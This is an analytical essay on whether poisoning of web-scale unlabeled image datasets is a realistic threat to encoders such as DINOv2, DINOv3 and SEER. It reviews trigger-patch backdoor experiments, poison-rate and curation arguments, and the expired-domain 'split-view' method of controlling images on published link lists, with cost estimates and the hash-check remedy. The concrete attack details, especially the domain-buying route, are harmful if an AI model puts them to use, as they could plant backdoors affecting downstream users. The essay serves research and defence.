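# How realistic are threat models for poisoning web-scale unlabeled image collections?

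## How encoders learn from unlabeled images, and the standard poisoning experiment

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants altered material where a developer will later collect it to train a machine learning model. One possible target is an image encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a vector of features (a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers) that other systems use. The largest encoders learn from hundreds of millions or billions of unlabeled web images that nobody has checked individually. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, froze the weights of one such encoder from Meta and still reached leading results in object detection and image segmentation by training only the parts on top of it. A hidden fault in such an encoder could pass to every system that relies on it.

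In laboratory experiments, a few hundred altered pictures can create such a fault in a small encoder. Whether the same threat is realistic at web scale is an open question, and the answer depends on how these networks learn and what the experiments measured.

### Learning without labels

Training on unlabeled images, or self-supervised learning, usually starts by making two altered views of one picture, for instance by cropping different parts and shifting the colours. The software passes both views through the network and adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring the two feature vectors closer together, then repeats this over millions of pictures. Two crops of the same dog differ in position, size and colour, so a network that gives them similar vectors has to pick up on what they still share, which is mostly the dog. The network could also make the vectors match by giving every picture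 the same vector, and training methods differ largely in how they prevent this.

Contrastive learning, as in SimCLR and MoCo, trains a network to produce similar representations for two views of the same picture and dissimilar ones for views of different pictures. Self-distillation, as in BYOL and the DINO models, trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's own. Masked reconstruction hides part of a picture and trains the network to predict the missing content, which in masked autoencoders is the raw pixels.

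For contrastive learning the mathematics is short. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, give a loss that for a single picture *i* comes to

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^1, z_i^2)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^1, z_i^2)/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^1, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i^1$ and $z_i^2$ are the feature vectors of the two views, the $z_k$ are those of other pictures, sim is a measure of similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the comparison separates near from far. The loss falls as the two views grow alike relative to everything else. No term in it refers to what the picture shows. A coloured sticker that appears in both crops can therefore lower the loss just as a dog can. That is an inference from the formula, but it fits the explanation that the inventors of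 the standard attack give for their results.

The web-scale encoders combine two of these ideas. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trained a student and a teacher on different crops of the same picture. It also masked patches of the student's input and had the student predict the teacher's features for those patches. DINOv3 keeps both objectives.

Training uses no labels, so researchers need a separate test of what the encoder has learned, usually a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute features for a set of labelled images, and fit a simple classifier that scores each category as a weighted sum of the features. The classifier's accuracy on new images measures how well the features already separate the categories, because a weighted sum can do little to create a distinction that is missing from the features. The result depends somewhat on settings. Oquab and colleagues,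 for example, fit many such classifiers with different learning rates and feature combinations and report the best. Poisoning researchers also use the probe to see which category the classifier assigns to images that carry the attacker's mark.

### How large the training sets are

Poisoning experiments mostly use training sets far smaller than those behind web-scale encoders. ImageNet-100, a random 100 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-1k, has about 127,000 training images, according to Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*. By contrast, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, trained the encoder SEER on a billion random public Instagram images without filtering them or removing duplicates. Meta's researchers assembled the LVD-142M and LVD-1689M collections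 for DINOv2 and DINOv3.

| Training set | Images | Size relative to ImageNet-100 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.4 |
| STL-10 | 100,000 unlabeled, 5,000 labelled | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | about 127,000 | 1 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 | 10 |
| LVD-142M | 142,109,386 | 1,100 |
| SEER's Instagram images | about 1 billion | 7,900 |
| LVD-1689M | 1,689 million | 13,300 |

A training set like the LVD collections starts as a raw collection of images, called the pool, which comes from a web crawl or a feed of public posts. Automatic steps, together called curation, then choose the training set from the pool. They apply safety filters, remove near-duplicates, and either favour images similar to trusted datasets or sample more evenly across groups of similar images. SEER and the laboratory experiments use almost no curation.

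### Poisons, triggers and backdoors

A poison is an image that an attacker has made or altered and placed where someone will collect it for training. In the attacks discussed here, the poisons carry a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, which the attacker later adds to other images. The attacker wants the encoder to learn a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. If the backdoor works, the encoder maps a bicycle picture containing the trigger to features like those of, say, a Rottweiler, and downstream systems will mistake the bicycle for one. In this example, Rottweiler is the target category.

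The poison count is the number of poisons in the training set, and the poison rate is their share of all training images. The two are interchangeable for a single dataset, but the same count gives very different rates across the dataset sizes in the table. Calculated from those sizes, 650 poisons are 0.5% of ImageNet-100 and about 0.00004% of LVD-1689M.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the encoder itself, without touching the training data. The usual example is *BadEncoder* (2021), which, according to *DEFUSE* (2026), adds a term to the training loss that moves triggered images onto the target category in feature space. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) contrasts this direct modification of an encoder's parameters with the data poisoning in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021). An attacker who tampers with the encoder already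 controls the model file, which the victim has to download from them, whereas one who poisons web data controls only some images and depends on the victim's training to create the backdoor. Dai and colleagues make the same distinction and consider poisoning without labels harder, since the attacker can alter neither the annotations nor the loss. They also exclude attacks on models that learn from captioned images, reasoning that altering a caption is much like altering a label. High success rates for tampering or for poisoned captions are thus weak evidence about unlabeled web images.

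### The experiment of Saha and colleagues

In the threat that Saha and colleagues describe, an attacker posts altered pictures on the public web and waits for a scraper to collect some of them. The attacker has no influence over the training and doesn't need to know anything about the network's architecture or settings. Saha and colleagues give SEER's billion Instagram pictures as an example of a collection that surely nobody has inspected.

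The experiment poisons ImageNet-100 directly, without going through the web. For each run, the researchers picked one category at random as the target and pasted a trigger, a 50-by-50-pixel coloured square, at a random position on half of that category's roughly 1,300 training images. They left the rest unchanged, so about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set, were poisoned. They trained an encoder on the whole set without labels, then fitted a linear probe on a clean, labelled 1% of the images, about 13 per category. They ran the probe on the 5,000 validation images both with and without the trigger. They measured the attack's success by counting false positives, which are images from other categories that the probe assigns to the target. The maximum is 4,950, since 50 of the validation images belong to the target category.

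The experiment was repeated for ten pairs of category and trigger. A small network, ResNet-18, was trained with each of three methods: MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, a relative of BYOL that also pulls a picture towards its nearest neighbours. False positives on triggered images averaged 461 for MoCo v2 (about 9% of the possible maximum), 1,442 for BYOL (about 29%) and 830 for MSF (about 17%). The percentages are calculated from the counts.

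Those counts need a baseline, because a mediocre classifier produces false positives for every category even without an attack. A probe that classifies about half of 5,000 images correctly makes some 2,500 errors, or about 25 per category if they spread evenly over 100 categories. Averaging the ten pairs in the paper's results gives similar figures for encoders trained on clean data, with about 30 false positives on triggered images for MoCo v2, 32 for BYOL and 17 for MSF. The paper's printed averages are lower and match only the first five pairs. Using the ten-pair averages, the attack multiplied false positives by roughly 15, 45 and 50, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the poisoning. The probe on the poisoned MoCo v2 encoder scored 50.1%, against 49.9% for the clean encoder, and the other two poisoned encoders also scored slightly above their clean counterparts.

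The individual results behind these averages vary widely. The last column of the table below comes from Qian and colleagues, who attacked the same ten categories at the same poison rate but used a newer training method, MoCo v3, and a larger network, ViT-B. They report the share of non-target images that the probe assigns to the target, averaged over five runs.

| Target category | MoCo v2, false positives | BYOL, false positives | MSF, false positives | MoCo v3 with ViT-B, success rate |
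|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 | 966 | 14 | 63.9% |
| Tabby cat | 1,480 | 1,869 | 35 | 61.8% |
| Ambulance | 103 | 916 | 2,520 | 9.6% |
| Pickup truck | 96 | 378 | 334 | 9.3% |
| Laptop | 525 | 1,823 | 1,321 | 52.4% |
| Goose | 352 | 2,635 | 607 | 35.5% |
| Pirate ship | 466 | 1,045 | 1,435 | 22.2% |
| Gas mask | 235 | 3,682 | 1,309 | 58.8% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 243 | 289 | 624 | 32.2% |
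| American lobster | 653 | 820 | 103 | 42.5% |
| Average | 461 | 1,442 | 830 | 38.8% |

With BYOL, a trigger sent about three-quarters of all eligible images to "gas mask" but only 6% to "vacuum cleaner" (my calculation). Some of this variation is more than luck, because ambulance and pickup truck are the two weakest targets for MoCo v2 and again for MoCo v3, which different researchers tested on a different network. But ambulance is the strongest target for MSF, so nobody could have predicted how vulnerable a category would be. Each category also has its own trigger, so it is impossible to tell whether the result for Rottweiler, for example, is due to the category or to its particular coloured square.

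The two near-zero entries for MSF do not necessarily mean that the trigger had no effect. With Rottweiler as the target, the probe wrongly classified only 14 triggered images as Rottweilers, about as many as with a clean encoder. Yet its accuracy on triggered images was 39%, against 54% for the clean encoder, so the trigger was clearly causing errors, just not the intended ones. When Saha and colleagues fitted the probe on 10% of the labels, the same encoder produced 382 Rottweiler false positives. More labels also raised the average counts, to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF. The count therefore depends partly on the classifier that a downstream user trains. Dai and colleagues, who re-ran six poisoning attacks in one framework, similarly found that triggered images cluster in feature space regardless of their content, even when the attack success rate is low. They also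 found that the success of Saha and colleagues' attack varies strongly with the resolution of the dataset, but little with the training method.

Qian and colleagues tracked when the backdoor appears during training. With laptop as the target, false positives rose from 114 after 20 passes through the data to 416 after 40 and 2,390 after 60. They then stayed between about 2,100 and 2,600 up to pass 200, while ordinary accuracy kept rising, from 52% to 69%. With goose as the target, false positives rose more slowly and steadily. Longer training did not remove the backdoor in either case.

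### Why the attack works

Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the trigger is easy to learn. It has a rigid shape and looks nearly the same in both views, so the network can satisfy its objective by learning to detect it. Because the trigger occurs only on pictures of one category, the network learns it as part of that category's usual context. At test time, the network's response to the trigger is strong enough to outweigh its response to the rest of the picture.

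Two results count against the alternative explanation that the attack works when one crop contains the trigger and the other misses it, so that training pulls "trigger" towards "Rottweiler". Putting the trigger in only one of the two views reduced false positives for MoCo v2 from 461 to 52. Adding a further 0.5% of random pictures with the trigger in both views, to help the network learn the mark itself, left the count at 47.

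An untargeted version of the attack, meant only to lower accuracy, supports the same conclusion. The trigger was pasted on 5% of all training images, about 6,500 pictures from every category. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 46.6% to 41.7%, averaged over five triggers. Nearly two-thirds of that drop came from a single trigger, and another had no effect (calculated from the reported results). The paper calls the drop much lower than in the targeted attack, but the targeted attack lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by an average of 4.5 points at a 0.5% poison rate, compared with 4.9 points here (also calculated). It is fairer to say that ten times as many poisoned images did about the same damage when they had no common category for the model to associate with the trigger.

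If matching two views makes an encoder vulnerable, methods that do not match views should resist the attack. Two older methods did. Jigsaw, which learns by reordering image pieces, and RotNet, which learns by recognising rotations, averaged 58 and 63 false positives on triggered images, barely above the clean level. They also make poor encoders, with probe accuracies near 20%. For the masked autoencoder, a modern method, false positives rose only from 13 to 82. This result is hard to compare with the others because masked autoencoders do badly with a linear probe on so few labels. The whole network was therefore retrained on 1% of the labelled data, which may itself have erased part of the backdoor. The paper leaves the cause open. DINOv2 and DINOv3 do match different crops of one picture, so by this explanation they should be vulnerable, but that is only an inference because they also train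 with a masked objective.

### Fewer poisons, and a larger dataset

Saha and colleagues tested how well the attack works with fewer poisons, using MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. They tried poison rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which works out to about 1,300, 650, 260, 130 and 65 poisons. At 1%, where every training picture of the target category carried the trigger, false positives averaged 1,683. Halving the poisons cut that by almost three-quarters, to 461. At 0.05% the count was almost the same as for a clean encoder, and Saha and colleagues list failure at very low rates among the limitations of their method.

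Three quantities fell together in the experiment, and any of them could explain why the attack stopped working at the lowest setting: the poisons were 0.05% of the dataset, numbered only 65, and amounted to only 5% of the target category. The experiment therefore cannot establish 0.05% as a general threshold for the attack. The paper suggests that a few hundred poisons might be enough in a much larger dataset with more pictures per category, but it does not test this.

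They ran two attacks on ImageNet-1k, which is ten times larger than ImageNet-100, again with MoCo v2. In the first, they poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler pictures, a poison rate of 0.1%. On triggered validation images, the probe gave 1,013 false positives for Rottweiler, against 52 with a clean encoder. The poison count and the share of the category match the 1% runs on ImageNet-100, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the effect of a larger dataset. The attack was much weaker by this measure, with false positives falling from about 34% of the eligible images on ImageNet-100 to about 2% of the 50,000 validation images on ImageNet-1k (calculated from the counts).

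That figure probably overstates the decline. ImageNet-1k contains many dog breeds, and the probe labelled many of the triggered images as breeds similar to the Rottweiler. The top categories for false positives included Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke and Entlebucher. Accuracy on triggered images counts all of these errors, whichever breed the probe picks. The poisoned encoder got 32% fewer triggered images right than a clean one on ImageNet-100, and 22% fewer on ImageNet-1k (my arithmetic). The loss is still smaller on the larger dataset, but by much less than a factor of seventeen. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because they set one category on one dataset against an average of ten on the other, and results varied a lot between categories.

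The second run spread the same number of poisons over ten kinds of cat, from Persian cat to jaguar, with the trigger on a tenth of the pictures of each. Five of the ten categories with the most false positives on triggered images were cats, led by Egyptian cat with 1,538, tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561. The paper gives no clean-encoder counts for these categories, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, Egyptian cat had more false positives than Rottweiler had in the first run, although nine in ten of the Egyptian cat training pictures were clean.

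## Three views of what the laboratory results show

Saha and colleagues poisoned datasets more than a thousand times smaller than the one used to train DINOv3. Some researchers treat such small experiments as a direct warning about web-scale encoders. Others argue that poisoning research assumes attackers have more advantages than real ones would. It is also possible that small experiments can't settle the question either way. Few papers argue fully for any one of these positions, so making the full case for one requires combining several sources with some inference.

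### The risk carries over to web-scale encoders

The argument for taking the laboratory results at face value has four steps:

1. Nobody looks at web images one by one before training, so an attacker can get poisons into the training set.
2. Web-scale encoders learn in much the same way as small ones, so they share the weakness that the attack exploits.
3. Success depends on how many poisons there are, and a few hundred are enough even among a billion images.
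4. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in a web-scale encoder at little cost.

Saha and colleagues point out that checking unlabeled images by hand costs about as much as labelling them. Developers use unlabeled data largely to avoid that cost, so they are unlikely to start checking. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) conclude that, because people don't review the data, "the likelihood of at least one adversary is high". They attacked models of the same kind as CLIP, OpenAI's encoder trained on captioned web images. Developers of such models clean their data automatically, but Carlini and Terzis note that this cleaning was not meant as a security measure.

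*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) goes further and concludes that attackers could cheaply poison such datasets today, and that corrupting 0.01% of the examples is enough. It leaves for future research the case of an attacker who can edit only the raw content and not the labels or other accompanying data, which is the position of anyone poisoning unlabeled images.

The claim that these methods share a weakness depends on Saha and colleagues' explanation that matching two views of an image makes an encoder vulnerable. They believe that almost every leading self-supervised method has this bias toward matching views, and those methods would include DINOv2 and DINOv3.

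Saha and colleagues conjecture that a few hundred poisons could work in a huge dataset as they did in a small one. They reason that a much larger collection would hold more pictures of each category, so even a low poisoning rate could mean a large number of poisons. They conclude that an attacker might succeed "by poisoning only a few hundred images".

The conjecture that a few hundred poisons would work in a larger dataset rests on the unstated premise that success depends on the number of poisons, while their rate and the share of the target category matter little. A larger dataset makes room for many poisons at a low rate, but that doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough. In a billion images, 500 poisons are 0.00005% of the total, a thousandth of the rate at which the attack had already failed on ImageNet-100 (calculated here). There is some support for the premise from language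 models. In the pretraining experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the success of a backdoor depended on the number of poisons and showed no dependence on the size of the dataset.

Later papers on attacks often extend laboratory results to web-scale data in their opening lines. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) begin with CLIP and DINOv2 and warn that "the uncurated nature of these data" brings a significant risk of contamination, although DINOv2's training set went through several automatic curation steps. They then cite Carlini and Terzis for the claim that an attacker can make a model misread triggered images by corrupting one millionth of its training data. But that figure is for an attack on one particular picture. The backdoors in the same work needed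 0.01% of the data, a hundred times as much, and both attacks relied on captions.

Chen and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 and a set of 50,000 captioned images. On ImageNet-100, with about 650 poisons, the attack succeeded on 65% to 97% of triggered images, depending on the training method. For the captioned images, they trained one CLIP model from scratch and fine-tuned two released models, CLIP and the similar SigLIP. Success rates were 93% to 100%. They describe the 250 pictures behind their poisons as 0.05% of the captioned set, although 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%. Their attack was stronger than Saha and colleagues' at the same poison count. The results are relevant to DINOv2 only because its training method is similar to those they tested.

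Four of the same researchers later wrote *The Platonic Defense*, which again warns that attackers can inject malicious samples into unlabeled training data. Yet their defence compares a suspect encoder with public encoders that they assume are clean, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. The assumption may be only a practical convenience, but it is in some tension with the warning.

The general concern that web-scale training data can be poisoned remains common. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which proposes a way to detect triggered images at test time, starts from the premise that training on internet-scale data gives attackers more openings. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, extend the concern to curation. They describe three automated pipelines for building web-scale datasets, including DINOv2's, and argue that all three depend on unvetted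 sources, which opens "multiple avenues for potential poisoning attacks". Their experiments test a detector on altered ImageNet and face pictures but do not measure how many poisoned images would survive a pipeline.

### The laboratory overstates the risk

Most published criticism of unrealistic threat models concerns poisoning in general rather than the poisoning of encoders. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) has a section on such models, which gives the example of an attacker who controls almost the whole training set and notes that success under those conditions is not very surprising. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) also lists impractical threat models first among the field's open problems. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-tested attacks on ordinary supervised classifiers and concluded that existing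 methods "may not generalize to realistic settings".

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on attackers' access. It reports a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry and describes research as "often too generous with the attacker". In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers covered by an earlier review, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other 12 they altered less than 10%. Among the practitioners surveyed, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said that the data were publicly accessible. A backdoor attacker must also submit images containing the trigger later, and only 4.7% of practitioners reported outside access to both training and test data.

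These figures apply only partly to web-scale encoders. An attacker doesn't need access to a company's files if the company collects pictures the attacker has posted, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this route. About 10% of respondents whose data were closed to outsiders still took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. Almost half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by others, so a backdoor in a widely used encoder could reach companies whose own data are secure. Saha and colleagues' poison rate of 0.5% is also far below the fractions that Grosse and colleagues criticise.

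*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) concerns language models, a closer parallel to web-scale encoders. It accepts that much of the training data for language models comes from the web, but stresses that developers clean it thoroughly before use. It concludes that researchers have not sufficiently justified assuming that attackers can manipulate the data.

Applied to image encoders, the sceptical argument becomes:

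1. The standard attack worked when the poisons made up half of the target category and 0.5% of the dataset.
2. It failed when they made up about 5% of the category and 0.05% of the dataset.
3. In a web-scale collection, a realistic attacker's poisons would fall far below both levels.
4. Curation then discards most of the pool, including most of the poisons.
5. Too few poisons remain for the encoder to learn the backdoor.

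The third step rests on dilution, the fall in the poison rate when clean data are added and the number of poisons stays fixed. Even to reach the rate at which Saha and colleagues' attack failed, an attacker would need about 71,000 poisons in LVD-142M and about 845,000 in LVD-1689M (arithmetic). Carlini and Terzis similarly calculated that, at the rates earlier attacks on supervised models required, an attacker targeting CLIP would have to modify a million images. They call this "not realistic" and use it to motivate a search for attacks that need fewer poisons.

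The poisoned share of the target category poses a similar problem. When half of a category's images carry the trigger, there is one poisoned image for every clean one. To match that ratio on the web, an attacker would have to post as many altered Rottweiler pictures as the collection has clean ones. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and it assumes that the ratio matters.

Theory offers some support for dilution. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to make a given prediction, then any defence can tolerate at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisons in a dataset of *N* examples. For a fixed task, this limit would grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. But the limit applies to the best possible defence, and ordinary training might fail with far fewer poisons.

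The point about curation is an inference from published facts about the pipelines. According to Gupta and Passerone, DINOv2's curation reduced 1.2 billion candidate images to 142 million, about 12%. If poisons survived curation at the same rate, an attacker would need roughly 5,500 in the pool to get 650 into the training set. The attacker would need more if the poisons looked unlike the images the pipeline tends to select. The inference does not apply to SEER, which was trained on unfiltered images.

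### Small experiments settle nothing either way

A more agnostic position grants that the attacks are real and that their conditions were favourable, but denies that either fact predicts what happens at web scale. It needs only three premises:

1. The strength of an attack changes a lot with details of the experiment, and not in a consistent direction.
2. Web-scale curation and training differ from the laboratory in ways that could weaken an attack or strengthen it.
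3. Only a test that includes those differences can show which effect is larger.

Published results support the first premise well. On supervised classifiers, Schwarzschild and colleagues found no consistent trend when they changed the size of the dataset and kept the poison rate at 1%. For encoders, Chen and colleagues re-ran Saha and colleagues' attack on ImageNet-100 with the same kind of network and about 650 poisons. They report success rates of 51% for MoCo v2 and 70% for BYOL, compared with about 9% and 29% when calculated from the original counts. The two sets of tests clearly differed in more than the attack, since Chen and colleagues' MoCo v2 classifier got about 68% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 50% in the original.

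Attack success varies unpredictably even between two small datasets. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Saha and colleagues' attack on BYOL succeeded more often on ImageNet-100 (70%) than on CIFAR-10 (40%), but on SimCLR it succeeded less often (34% on ImageNet-100 and 69% on CIFAR-10). The poison rates weren't equal, since the CIFAR-10 runs used about 2,500 poisons, which works out to 5% of that dataset and not the 0.5% that the paper states. In both datasets, though, the number of poisons equalled half the images in one category. CTRL, an attack with an invisible trigger, succeeded on 11% to 22% of CIFAR-10 images but on less than 5% of ImageNet-100 images with every training method. Someone extrapolating from these results could predict stronger or weaker attacks on larger datasets, depending on which attack and training method they chose.

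The second premise is an inference from how the pipelines work. Removing near-duplicates could delete a batch of similar poisons, or miss them because the pictures underneath the triggers differ. Selecting images that resemble those in trusted datasets could discard poisons that look odd, but it could also favour poisons built from clear pictures of the target category, which attackers often use. Sampling more evenly across groups of similar images could give a small, unusual group more weight than it had in the pool. Training may also differ, for example in network size and how many times the encoder sees each picture.

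Such tests are rare partly because they require so much computing power. Saha and colleagues chose a small network and ImageNet-100 partly to limit the computing needed to train these methods to a reasonable accuracy. Carlini and Terzis wrote that testing three poison rates takes about 10,000 GPU-hours, on a dataset of only 3 million captioned images. In 2022, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* listed attacks on large-scale models as the second open problem and described the field as "still at a very early stage".

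### Where the views part

All three positions share the premises that poisons can create a backdoor in a small encoder and that nobody examines a billion training images by hand. They differ on the points below. Some entries are inferences from the arguments above, since few sources address every point.

| Question | The risk carries over | The laboratory overstates it | Small experiments settle nothing |
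|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get enough images into the pool? | Yes, by posting them publicly | Researchers assume more access than attackers have | It depends on how each collection is made |
| Must poisons make up a large share of the target category? | No, a few hundred are enough | Yes, as in the standard attack | The experiments changed this share together with the count and the rate |
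| Does the count or the rate matter? | The count | The rate, so dilution protects large datasets | Either could, and the answer may vary with the training method |
| Do the experiments measure the real risk? | Yes, because the learning principle is the same | No, the conditions favour the attacker | Results depend too much on the settings |
| What does curation do to poisons? | It was not built to stop an attacker | It discards most of them | Each step could remove or concentrate them |
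| Can developers find the poisons? | Inspection costs too much | Cleaning and quality control catch many | Small tests do not show what happens among billions of images |

The disagreement over counts and rates greatly changes the estimate of how many poisons an attacker needs. Suppose DINOv2's curation keeps poisons at the same 12% rate as other images. If 650 poisons in the training set are enough, the attacker has to place about 5,500 in the pool. If poisons must make up 0.5% of the training set, the attacker has to place 6 million, about 1,100 times as many.

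## Whether an attacker can get images into the pool

The three views part first over access: whether an outsider can get altered images into a pool at all, and how many. There are four main routes:

- publishing pictures on a website and waiting for a crawler to find them;
- posting them on a social platform from which a developer draws images;
- buying a web address that already appears on a published list of training images;
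- editing a public site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it for training.

Publishing or posting images takes only a website or an account, but the attacker can't tell beforehand which images a developer will collect. Buying a web address that is already on an image list costs money, but makes collection nearly certain for anyone who later downloads the list. Editing Wikipedia is free, but moderators often revert vandalism within minutes, so the attacker has to make the edit just before the site is copied. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, before allowing for bans and limits on editing. Wikipedia edits matter more for text than for images, although some image lists link to pictures in Wikipedia articles.

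### Buying an address on a published list

Many of the largest public image datasets provide links to pictures on the public web instead of the pictures themselves. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, publishes several of these datasets, which contain only links and metadata such as captions, according to its *Questions, answered*. Anyone training on the pictures has to download them from their original addresses, sometimes years after the dataset's compilers saw them. LAION took the links in LAION-400M from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021.

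Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and then anyone can buy them. A new owner can serve any picture at the old address. Everyone who later downloads the images on the list receives that picture, even though the list has not changed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* calls this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

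To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if every lookup failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They calculated how many images an attacker could control by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images bought (arithmetic) | Full downloads per month |
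|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 | at least 10 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 | at least 7 |

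At July 2023 prices, even $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection.

This attack only affects people who download the listed images after the domains change hands. The researchers therefore bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their domains, including some from all six. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. This count leaves out people who download only part of a list, which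 is common with billion-image lists.

They also tested whether swapped pictures would affect a model by replacing 1,000 pictures for each of ten targets in a local copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on the result. For six of the ten targets, the model gave one chosen picture the wrong label that the attacker wanted. The attacker could not edit the captions but could choose addresses whose captions already contained the desired word. Because the attack relies on captions, the result does not show whether poisoning would work in unlabeled training. Getting images into the pool may even be easier in that case, since the attacker can use any address on the list whatever its caption, though this is an inference.

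### What maintainers have done since

The proposed remedy is an integrity check using cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Practically any change to a file changes its hash. The maintainer stores a hash for each picture when compiling the list, and the download software discards any picture that no longer matches its hash.

Six datasets now come with such hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of their paper, had no hashes.

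The hash check also rejects pictures that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing or re-encoding. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Someone who enforced the check would keep only a third of the dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional for this reason. A more tolerant hash would keep resized pictures, but an attacker can fool it.

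Conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in the checks themselves. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. Both points seem right. The weakness is in how people distribute datasets, and maintainers can fix it, but the fix has drawbacks that many users don't want to accept.

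When LAION (2024) announced Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned list of 5.5 billion links and captions, it said it had computed image hashes in early 2023 in response to this research. Users who check the hashes will accept only images that have not changed since then. However, the links come from web crawls up to September 2022, so if someone replaced an image before LAION computed the hashes, the replacement would pass the check. The hashes also don't protect against poisoned images that were on the page from the start.

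### The pools behind SEER, DINOv2 and DINOv3

The $60 estimate depends on a public list of image addresses, which lets an attacker see where training images will come from. People keep downloading from the list, so an attacker who buys a domain on it today can change the images that next month's users receive. Meta collected the pools for SEER, DINOv2 and DINOv3 itself, so an attacker had no list of their contents to work from. The estimate would apply more directly to an encoder whose developers downloaded the training images from a published list.

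DINOv2 comes closest to the situation with LAION's lists. Oquab and colleagues extracted image links from web pages in a public repository of crawled data, which they don't name, and then downloaded the images. A domain could have changed hands between the crawl and the download, but an attacker would have had to guess that Meta would use this repository and buy the domain before an unannounced download. Buying a domain now can't change DINOv2, because the download is over. A more realistic attacker would put poisoned images on many ordinary pages and hope that a future developer collects them.

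Instagram keeps its users' pictures on its own systems, so an attacker can't use expired domains and has to post images there. For SEER's random sample, Goyal and colleagues excluded images from the European Union and refreshed the collection every 90 days. A picture posted after one collection could therefore have entered the next. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version, which again used a billion random images. A sample of 10 million included pictures from 192 countries, so the range of contributors was wide.

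DINOv3's pool is much larger, with about 17 billion images that Siméoni and colleagues collected from public Instagram posts. They don't say how they chose the posts or whether they excluded any countries or kinds of account.

In the table below, the entries on who could contribute and whether an attacker could confirm collection are inferences from these descriptions.

| | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | SEER |
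|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Web pages in a public crawl repository | Public Instagram posts | Public Instagram images from outside the EU |
| Images | 1.2 billion after initial filtering | About 17 billion | 1 billion |
| Who could contribute | Anyone whose page the crawler visited | Probably anyone with a public account | Anyone with a public account outside the EU |
| Could an attacker confirm collection? | In part, from server logs | No obvious way | No obvious way |
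| Checks before curation | Blocked unsafe or restricted addresses, filtered sexual content, removed duplicates, blurred faces | Instagram's moderation | None by the researchers beyond the EU exclusion |

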